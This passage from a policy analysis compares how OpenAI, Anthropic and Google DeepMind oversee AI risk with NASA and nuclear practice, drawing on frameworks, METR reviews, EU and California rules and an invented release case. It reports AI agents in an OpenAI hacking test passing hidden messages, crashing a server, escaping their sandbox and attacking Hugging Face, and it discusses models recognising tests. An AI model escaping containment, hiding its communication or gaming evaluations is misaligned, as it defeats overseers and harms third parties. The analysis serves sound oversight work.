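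Unless the trust requests an outside review, one is required only when a report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted important parts of the report. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are serious enough to require a review. This is a sensible safeguard because none of them alone can prevent a review by calling the redactions minor. But Anthropic decides whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply.

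Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously. At least one of the people who receive reports must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member must be available for complaints about the officer. The board hears about reports every quarter, including those that investigators did not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

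According to AIWI's analysis, the reporting policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy, and other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. A safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release therefore has no breach to report if the chief executive and the officer followed the procedure and judged the risk acceptable. At NASA, the researcher could file a formal dissent against the decision and take it as far as the Administrator. At Anthropic, they can criticise the draft report, and their comments should reach the board and the trust, but nobody has to answer them.

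At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full Risk Report, which lets them check what the company tells the public. Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

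### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of bodies that could approve the response to a model nearing a capability threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. That April, the company said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Legg knows the subject well but is also one of the company's senior research figures.

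A list of examples does not establish which council must agree. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Its panel gave Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Anthropic a B. These grades are the opinions of seven experts on evidence collected up to 3 June, before OpenAI's summer reorganisation. They also depend heavily on what each company discloses, so Google DeepMind may have clearer rules than outsiders can see.

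Google DeepMind is a division of Google and has no counterpart to OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. The table gives the latest public information on each job.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a model | Safety teams (August 2026) | Internal experts (July 2026) | Internal teams (February 2025) |
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group (April 2025) | The same experts, with comments from other staff | Not clear |
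| Decide | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils approve responses to risk, but who has the final say is not clear |
| Delay from outside management | The foundation's committee | Board and trust, whose approval the policy requires in one case | Not clear (July 2026) |
| Evaluators' reporting line | Head of safety, then the vice-president of research and safety | Not set by the policy | Not clear |

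### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability and was running them in a sandbox meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model did most of the damage. That model was far from any release decision, so the intrusion is a good test of how safety information travels when no such decision is near.

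Staff had several warnings. Not For Private Gain pieced together this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated left messages for one another on an improvised board inside a company server. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
- On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
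- On 4 July the agents crashed the server. OpenAI patched and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- The agents found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.
- Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

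An OpenAI employee later acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests. Heidecke's departure became public only days before the attack, though nothing suggests the two were connected.

It is not publicly known who above the responders heard about any of this before July, or whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, the committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it included the tests. But the committee's best-known power is over releases, and no one was seeking approval for one.

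The way staff classified the problem may explain part of the silence. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A crashed server looks like a maintenance problem. Foam strikes on the shuttle and boric acid at Davis-Besse also spent years in the maintenance system, where nobody had the job of asking what the repeated cases had in common. OpenAI's plan after the intrusion includes a centralised incident response process, which should help if the people running it can recognise misbehaviour by a model as well as a broken server.

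A better reporting line would probably not have helped in May, because the team that saw the messages did not realise they had anything to report. It could have helped in July. By then the agents had brought down a server, and testing resumed three days later. An official outside the research organisation with the power to withhold consent could have asked for an explanation of the crash before the tests restarted. The advice of 27 June reflects the same assumption as at Davis-Besse, that a problem is not serious until someone proves it is.

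The work that went wrong was safety work, since OpenAI runs these tests to find out how dangerous its models are. Like production staff, safety staff can have deadlines and a stake in continuing. If the only independent check comes at release, no one independent oversees the tests.

OpenAI later paused part of its training and testing in August, as its next model, Astra, approached the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so by September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the intrusion a warning shot. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, which on paper is an improvement over a system centred on release.

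The public knows more about the agents than about the people in charge of them. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. The commission that investigated Challenger took sworn testimony from the managers on the teleconference, but no comparable account exists of why OpenAI's responders let the tests continue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents could help the company avoid questions about management's decisions. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

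California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Court proceedings may eventually show who knew what. Anthropic and Meta have had this problem too. Their models got into other organisations' systems during tests that lacked proper isolation.

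### Outsiders with inside access

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

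In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These evaluators report to their own organisations, so no manager at the AI company decides their pay or promotion. This makes them more independent of commercial management than any of the companies' own safety staff. But they have no power to stop anything, and their influence depends on what they see and publish. Redactions can remove details that readers need to judge a conclusion, and delays can hold back a warning until after the release it was about. The agreed scope can also limit what evaluators see, so an assessor invited to study one model's behaviour might never hear about a strange message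 board on a server.

Unlike the assessors at AI companies, bank examiners and resident inspectors at US nuclear plants are there because the law requires it, and their regulators can impose penalties. AI companies have invited their assessors and could presumably end the arrangement, though doing so soon after a critical report would look bad. The assessors need access to do their work, which gives them a reason to avoid quarrels. METR now works inside both companies, so it would not lose all its access in a dispute with one, but much of what outsiders know would come through a single organisation.

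### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must divide responsibility for severe risks among four roles:

- A supervisory board or another independent body oversees the company's handling of the risks.
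- Executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks those activities create.
- At least one executive supports and monitors risk management, and must not also run those activities.
- An internal audit function or its equivalent checks that the system works.

The scheme closely resembles the three lines model that internal auditors use, with the board added. Signatories must also give each role enough people, money, information and computing power. The code treats research as one of the activities that create risk, which supports the comparison between research leaders and production managers. An executive responsible for both research and safety, as Glaese's title suggests, therefore seems unable to fill the monitoring role. OpenAI could comply by giving that role to someone else. Anthropic faces a similar question if its Responsible Scaling Officer also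 helps run its research.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is OpenAI's public document for the code and for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, and it overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says remains the foundation of its approach. Campaigners object that only the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law, and that it omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the campaigners are right, OpenAI could weaken the advisory group without breaking the rule that carries a fine. American nuclear companies gained similar freedom when the regulator let them move some oversight arrangements out of their licences. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal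 obligations.

The California act took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

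The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A rule like this might have helped in the nuclear regulator's case against TVA and with one of the FAA's allegations against Boeing, both of which failed for lack of evidence about motive.

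The act's main weakness is its narrow coverage. It protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who maintains a server and notices agents passing messages through it might not qualify, either by role or by the size of the risk. They could still tell a supervisor, but the act would not require anyone to pass the information to a director.

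## Judging AI models without settled engineering standards

Safety officers and outside assessors at AI companies lack a set of requirements that other people have already accepted, which NASA's technical authorities have. If a valve misses the test margin in a NASA standard, the shortfall is a fact, and the project manager must ask for a waiver even if they think the margin is excessive. An engineer who refuses the waiver does not have to prove that the valve will fail.

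A requirement has this force because people outside the project wrote it, usually before the project began, and because the measurement has a known physical meaning. Engineers know the strength of steel well enough to tell from a pressure gauge how close a vessel is to bursting. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme depends on such requirements. When no requirement covers the point in dispute, as with the temperature of Challenger's booster joints in 1986, the engineer can only object.

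AI companies test whether a model can hack a network, help make a weapon or work alone for hours. But nobody has established how scores on these tests relate to the chance of a disaster, so that link is a matter of argument. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

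Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks most companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

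### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

An AI company's nearest equivalent to a pressure limit is a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how unstable these thresholds can be. The worry is that models able to do this research could produce more dangerous successors faster than anyone can develop safeguards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the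 risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund explain that a model would reach the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this definition for a higher threshold. The rewrite also replaced the affirmative case with a recommendation that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at this threshold.

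Anthropic may have replaced a test that it could no longer apply with confidence, or it may have moved the threshold as its models approached it. The public record fits both explanations. A NASA project could not have made such a change on its own, because it does not own the standard.

Anthropic soon had to clarify the new threshold too. Readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company said it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. The difference is large because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In May the company also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

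The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI as substantial but still short of a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in a longer private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There it gave a central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. An inspector with an accurate gauge could pass a vessel at 1.97 against a limit of two, but Anthropic's estimate was too uncertain to establish either compliance or a breach.

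Changing a requirement after failing to meet it is a different problem. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That is a sensible reason, and engineering bodies also revise their codes when a rule proves impractical, but here the company that missed the deadline was also the one that changed it.

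OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards for its highest level, "critical". In August 2026 OpenAI preliminarily determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability, and it later confirmed the rating while the safeguards were still unspecified. Not For Private Gain noted in September that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year.

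OpenAI adopted safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and more monitoring. The campaigners objected that the company was improvising them. The safeguards may be good, but without a list written in advance, nobody could establish that OpenAI had left one out. The threshold still had some effect, because OpenAI paused part of its training and testing before anyone had to show that Astra would do harm.

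### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Without settled standards, reviewers have to rely on expert judgment. The best public record of such judgment comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk at least five times since October 2025. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but usually found fault with the argument.

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed, but thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It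 relied partly on the model having already been in use for weeks without a major incident. That argument has the same weakness as Michael Griffin's appeal to the shuttle's flight record in 2006. In May 2026 METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but judged the evidence presented inadequate to establish it.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers that section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

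The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

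A reviewer's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. An inspector might pass a poor weld because it carries a light load, but that approval is no use once the load increases, and Anthropic's models become more capable every few months. A NASA engineer who received inadequate evidence could withhold a waiver, but METR's criticism did not put Anthropic in breach of anything, because the company's policy leaves it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

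For the November reviews, Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive internal data, but this did not remove the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. The difficulty is therefore partly scientific, and giving assessors more documents will not fully resolve it.

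Readers are in an even worse position, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

### What laws and standards bodies now fix

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish its own framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and takes account of national and international standards. The developer must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

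This gives an authority inside the company a firm rule to cite, since departing from the published framework breaks the law. But the company still chooses the thresholds, so it can comply by setting undemanding ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for its legal obligations contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both this framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

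The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four kinds of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic could remove nuclear weapons and hacking from its voluntary policy in February without giving a reason, but it must still assess them under the code. Signatories must also define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and justify that judgment in a report to the EU's AI Office. Each company still decides where to set the levels and how wide the margin should be.

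Standards bodies have mostly dealt with how companies organise their work. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, covers topics including policies, responsibilities and risk assessment, but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. The EU's AI Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised European standard replaces it. Cotra doubts that anyone could write good technical standards yet, because companies and outside scientists lack a shared understanding of how large the risk is, what each company does about it, and whether those measures work.

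### Ways to work without a code

An independent technical authority could still operate before AI engineering standards are settled, though its refusals could be challenged as one expert's opinion against another's. NASA's waiver decisions also require judgment, but its standards determine who has to request a waiver and what the dispute is about. An AI company could borrow several practices that partly serve the same purpose.

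The most important rule is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low and the evidence inadequate. That opinion means more work before the model proceeds if the company must show that it is safe, but lets the model through if a critic must show that it is dangerous. The rule settles what happens while experts disagree, as when NASA brought Starliner home without its crew, though not which of them is right. No test can prove that a harmful tendency is absent, so a determined sceptic could block every model unless the company and the authority agree beforehand how much evidence is enough.

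Experts who disagree about whether a model is safe can more easily agree on what to investigate if the company has to make its case in writing. Anthropic's August report already sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It rests on four weaker claims, each only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each of the four pieces of evidence halves the odds. If they are independent, together they cut the odds sixteenfold. If all four share a flaw, such as models recognising when they are being tested, the true reduction could be little more than a single halving. The experts can investigate whether the four pieces share a flaw, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe and one they have some hope of answering.

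A written argument can also become a formality, as the Nimrod's safety case did. The August report includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent critic of an assessment of Claude models. The numbered claims help only if someone outside the team that wrote them tries to disprove them.

Recorded precedents would limit how far an expert's opinion can drift. If the authority writes down each decision and its reasons, it has to explain why a similar model should get a different answer, and a manager can hold it to its earlier reasoning. But precedent is dangerous when the reasons are out of date. Shuttle managers justified continued flights by restating old assessments of foam loss. METR's agreement with Anthropic rested largely on the limits of the models at the time, so a useful record would include the level of ability at which the decision stops applying. Cotra would go further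 and publish the evidence, so that outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the company. The November redactions show how much of that evidence a company may refuse to publish.

Control over changes to the thresholds matters because a company could otherwise settle a dispute about a model by changing the threshold. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and lists them in its risk reports, but this doesn't prevent a change. An independent authority could be required to approve each change, and any model already in testing could stay under the old thresholds. The authority's view of a new threshold would still be an opinion, but it could check from records whether someone proposed the change before or after seeing a model's results.

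Without settled standards, provisional limits come closest to making a violation clear. Thiokol's 53°F minimum for the space shuttle's booster joints was one such limit. The engineers could not show that a joint would fail at 50°F, but the limit would have kept the shuttle within the temperatures of earlier launches. Its weakness was that they proposed it only the night before a launch.

For AI, the easiest limits to check are those on the conditions a model runs in. Engineers may argue for weeks about whether a model has a critical level of hacking ability, but they can quickly find out whether a test environment could reach the internet or whether monitoring software was running. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If a rule had required them, the team would have needed a waiver to start the tests without them, and applying the rule would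 not have required anyone to predict what the agents would do.

Someone still has to choose each limit, and a rival expert may call it arbitrary, but they can argue about it before there is a particular model to defend. Whoever sets the limit should also state what evidence would be enough to lift it, as the Navy did when it restricted each submarine's depth until the boat was recertified.

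## An AI release decision under an independent authority

A company that wanted its own version of recommendation R7.5-1 would need a counterpart for each duty the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed. The last column gives the nearest published arrangement, mostly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

| R7.5-1 | Counterpart at an AI company | Nearest published arrangement |
|---|---|---|
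| Develop and maintain technical standards | Own the capability thresholds and the tests for them | Anthropic: the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them |
| Be the only body that can waive them | Grant exceptions, such as a release without a required test | OpenAI: company leaders decide, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Analyse trends and risks | Compare test results and misbehaviour across successive models | Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months |
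| Own failure analysis and hazard reporting | Own the incident reports | OpenAI: response teams investigate under an incident response plan |
| Conduct integrated hazard analysis | Study how a model, its tools and its safeguards could fail together | OpenAI: a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with safeguards |
| Decide what is an anomaly | Decide whether odd model behaviour is an incident | OpenAI: the incident response plan sets a procedure |
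| Independently verify launch readiness | Check before release that staff finished the tests and that the safeguards work | OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, but its members are company leaders |
| Approve recertification terms | Decide when a changed model needs new tests | OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases |
| Take funding directly from headquarters | Have staff, computing power and access that research managers cannot withdraw | Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources for carrying out the policy |
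| Have no connection to cost or schedule | Have no responsibility for launch dates or revenue | EU Code of Practice: the executive who monitors risk must not run research or products |

Under an unusually explicit rule in OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These are sensible terms for a waiver, but the leaders who want the release also make the final decision on it.

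Most companies have published less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. They often could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. The scores cover written commitments, not practice, and several companies have since changed their frameworks.

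### An invented release

In this invented example, an AI company has 3,000 staff, 30 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. Its new model is ready for testing on 1 June, and the company plans to release it on 30 June. Under its published rule, a model that can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. Engineers would need 21 days to install them.

The testers finish on 15 June, and the model has solved 46 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would score 46 or lower about one time in four, so the result is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 50 per cent. The testers had only enough computing power to give the model one attempt at each task. Five attempts each would take another ten days, and the rule does not specify how many attempts count. In three test runs, the model tried to contact a server outside the test environment,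 but the network blocked it.

Real tests have had similar gaps. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

Suppose five attempts would raise the score to 57, though nobody knows this yet. Researchers have booked the company's spare computing power until 2 July to train another model.

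### Safety staff inside research

In the simplest arrangement, the testers answer to a head of safety, who answers to the vice-president of research and can only give advice.

On 15 June the lead tester tells the head of safety about the score, the single attempts and the blocked connections, and recommends a fuller test. The vice-president, who has promised the model for 30 June, hears this the next day and replies that the score of 46 is below the threshold of 50 and that the fuller test can wait until July. On 18 June the chief executive and the board learn from a summary that the model is below the threshold. The engineers who maintain the test network receive the report of the blocked connections and close it because the block worked.

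The decision takes three days, and only the vice-president or the chief executive could have stopped the release. The fuller test ends on 12 July with a score of 57, and the safeguards are ready on 2 August, 33 days after the public began using the model. In the meantime, the company could withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own computers, but not if anyone can download the model.

The vice-president can defeat this arrangement just by postponing a test, without overruling anyone. A tester then has no breach to report, because the company followed its rule as the vice-president read it.

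The vice-president would have had a harder time if the company treated a threshold as crossed unless its tests ruled that out. OpenAI says it has done this with some models. But the vice-president would still have been the one deciding whether a score of 46 ruled it out.

### Specialists who answer to a central officer

Now suppose a safety specialist works alongside the testers, but a central safety officer appraises and pays the specialist, as BP promised for its own specialists in 2010. The officer and the vice-president of research both report to the chief executive.

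The specialist attends the testers' meetings and learns on 5 June that they plan one attempt per task. The next day the officer asks for more computing power, and the vice-president refuses. The chief executive hears both of them on 12 June and allows a trial of five attempts at each of 20 of the tasks. By 18 June the model has solved 11 of the 20. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, so the officer and the vice-president can both cite the result in support of their positions.

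The chief executive compromises by releasing the model to 200 business customers on 30 June and delaying the public release until after the fuller test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes gradual release and restricted access as ways to match a release to its risk. NASA had no similar option, because a shuttle cannot be partly launched. When the fuller test produces a score of 57, the public release moves to 2 August. By then, the 200 customers have used the model without the stronger safeguards for 33 days.

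The specialist also reads the test logs and tells the officer about the blocked connections. The officer can order an investigation if they own the incident reports, but can only ask for one if the network engineers own them.

The dispute has taken 12 days, four times as long as the decision under the first arrangement. Only the chief executive could have stopped the release. A research manager could defeat the arrangement by settling the number of attempts before the specialist joins the team. Repeated appeals would also wear out the chief executive's patience.

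### An authority whose consent the company needs

In the strongest arrangement, a separate authority with 12 staff and its own computers reports to a committee of the board. The company cannot release a model without the authority's consent, but the chief executive can appeal a refusal to the committee. The authority also controls the threshold, so it decides how many attempts count.

The authority receives the score on 15 June and refuses consent on 17 June, ruling that the threshold refers to the best of five attempts. The same day it starts the fuller test on its own computers, which it has cut off from outside networks because of the blocked connections. The chief executive appeals on 18 June. Both sides put their cases in a joint memo, as in a NASA formal dissent, and the committee meets on 22 June. The committee could grant consent in its own name, but it waits because the result is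 due in five days. On 27 June the score comes back as 57. Engineers install the safeguards, and the company releases the model to the public on 18 July, 18 days late.

The example favours refusal because it assumes the doubters were right. The next table shows what would have happened if five attempts had produced a score of 44, and what happens if the authority has to wait for the research division's computers.

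| Arrangement | Five attempts give 57 | Five attempts give 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Public release on 30 June, safeguards on 2 August | Public release on 30 June |
| Embedded specialist | 200 customers on 30 June, public release on 2 August | 200 customers on 30 June, public release on 12 July |
| Consent required, own computers | Public release on 18 July | Public release on 30 June |
| Consent required, borrowed computers | Public release on 2 August | Public release on 12 July |

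The dates follow from invented numbers, so they don't estimate how real companies would perform. They do show why computing power matters as much as the right to refuse. A false alarm causes no delay if the authority has its own computers, but if it has to borrow them, every false alarm delays the company by 12 days, and the committee would soon start granting appeals. If the advisers had also had computers to run the fuller test themselves, the vice-president would have learned of the model's failure three days before the release and could only have gone ahead knowing about it.

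Managers can still get around the authority. If its consent is required only for public releases, they can call the model a preview or an update, or use it only inside the company. They can submit the results on 29 June, so that refusing would mean cancelling an announced launch. Over several years, they can hold the authority's computing budget steady while each new model takes more computing to test. If the committee that hears appeals listens only to the chief executive, an appeal will also return the decision to managers.

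### Where the comparison with aerospace and nuclear power breaks down

An AI company's authority has to judge a new and usually more capable model at each major release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between these releases at roughly 110 days. The shuttle flew more often, 135 times in 30 years or about once every 81 days, but NASA kept flying the same few vehicles, so its engineers could carry most of their knowledge from one launch to the next. A delay of 18 days would use up a sixth of the interval between AI releases, and a rival might release its own model in the meantime.

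Unlike a rocket before launch, a new AI model may already be in use before its release, with the company's staff using it to write code or run experiments for weeks. In the invented example, staff could have started on 1 June, before the testers had any results. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and its next Risk Report must review the decision to start using such a model. Both steps come after staff have begun using the model. For an independent authority to influence that decision, its consent would have to be required before internal use, perhaps separately for use by a few supervised staff, use across the whole company and unsupervised work.

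**Hazardous tests.** To measure what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and the Hugging Face intrusion began with a test of this kind. Other industries also run dangerous tests, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded during one in 1986. An AI authority may have to run the most dangerous tests itself. In the invented release, nobody independent checked the conditions of the authority's own test. Another office, such as the company's security department, would have to approve those conditions. Otherwise the authority would judge its own exceptions, as the manager of the shuttle's boosters did before Challenger.

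People who can get the best performance out of a model for a safety test can often do the same for a product, so an authority competes for staff with the research teams it checks. Its findings may also help those teams. If it shows that five attempts raise a score from 46 to 57, researchers learn something about making the model more capable, whereas an auditor who finds a missing test record at a nuclear plant does not make the reactor more powerful. Staff who move from research to the authority may also have to judge safeguards they helped design, and Gomez and colleagues think companies need cooling-off periods to prevent this.

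AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, whose value may depend on the next release. Suppose the head of the authority owns $5 million of them. A short delay that lowers the share price by 1 per cent would cost them $50,000, but a refusal that loses the company its lead and a fifth of its value would cost them $1 million. The conflict of interest is therefore greatest over the most important refusals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bars outside reviewers, and anyone above them in their own organisation, from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff. Its list of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties contains no similar limit. A company could pay the authority's staff in cash, but it might have to pay them a lot to match what they would earn in research.

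**Access.** Unlike spacecraft hardware, a model's weights can be copied, so each person with access adds to the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues conclude that auditors without technical information, such as test logs, cannot give meaningful assurance about the model itself. They suggest isolated workspaces and time-limited sessions. Apollo Research worked under similar limits when it read the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. These limits could weaken an authority whose consent is needed, because whoever controls access can slow its review.

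### Proposals for internal audit

The most developed proposals for AI companies would not create an authority with the power to refuse a release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends an internal audit team like the one in the three lines model. The team would not decide on releases. Its head would tell the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how large a risk is.

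Such a team could look for dangerous abilities that the company had not tested for, and challenge researchers who played down a worrying result. It could check whether staff were following the safety framework or only completing its paperwork. It could also hear from an engineer whose manager had threatened them over a safety concern. In the hypothetical release, an auditor would probably have noticed that the testers made only one attempt per task, though perhaps not until after the launch.

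Schuett concedes that audits would annoy busy researchers and might delay releases by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and AI, and a poor auditor might find nothing. He cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls in other industries. These studies only modestly support auditing AI companies, since an auditor can check a suspicious payment against a bank record but has no comparable record for a doubtful AI evaluation. Schuett thinks regulation will eventually be necessary because companies should not assess themselves.

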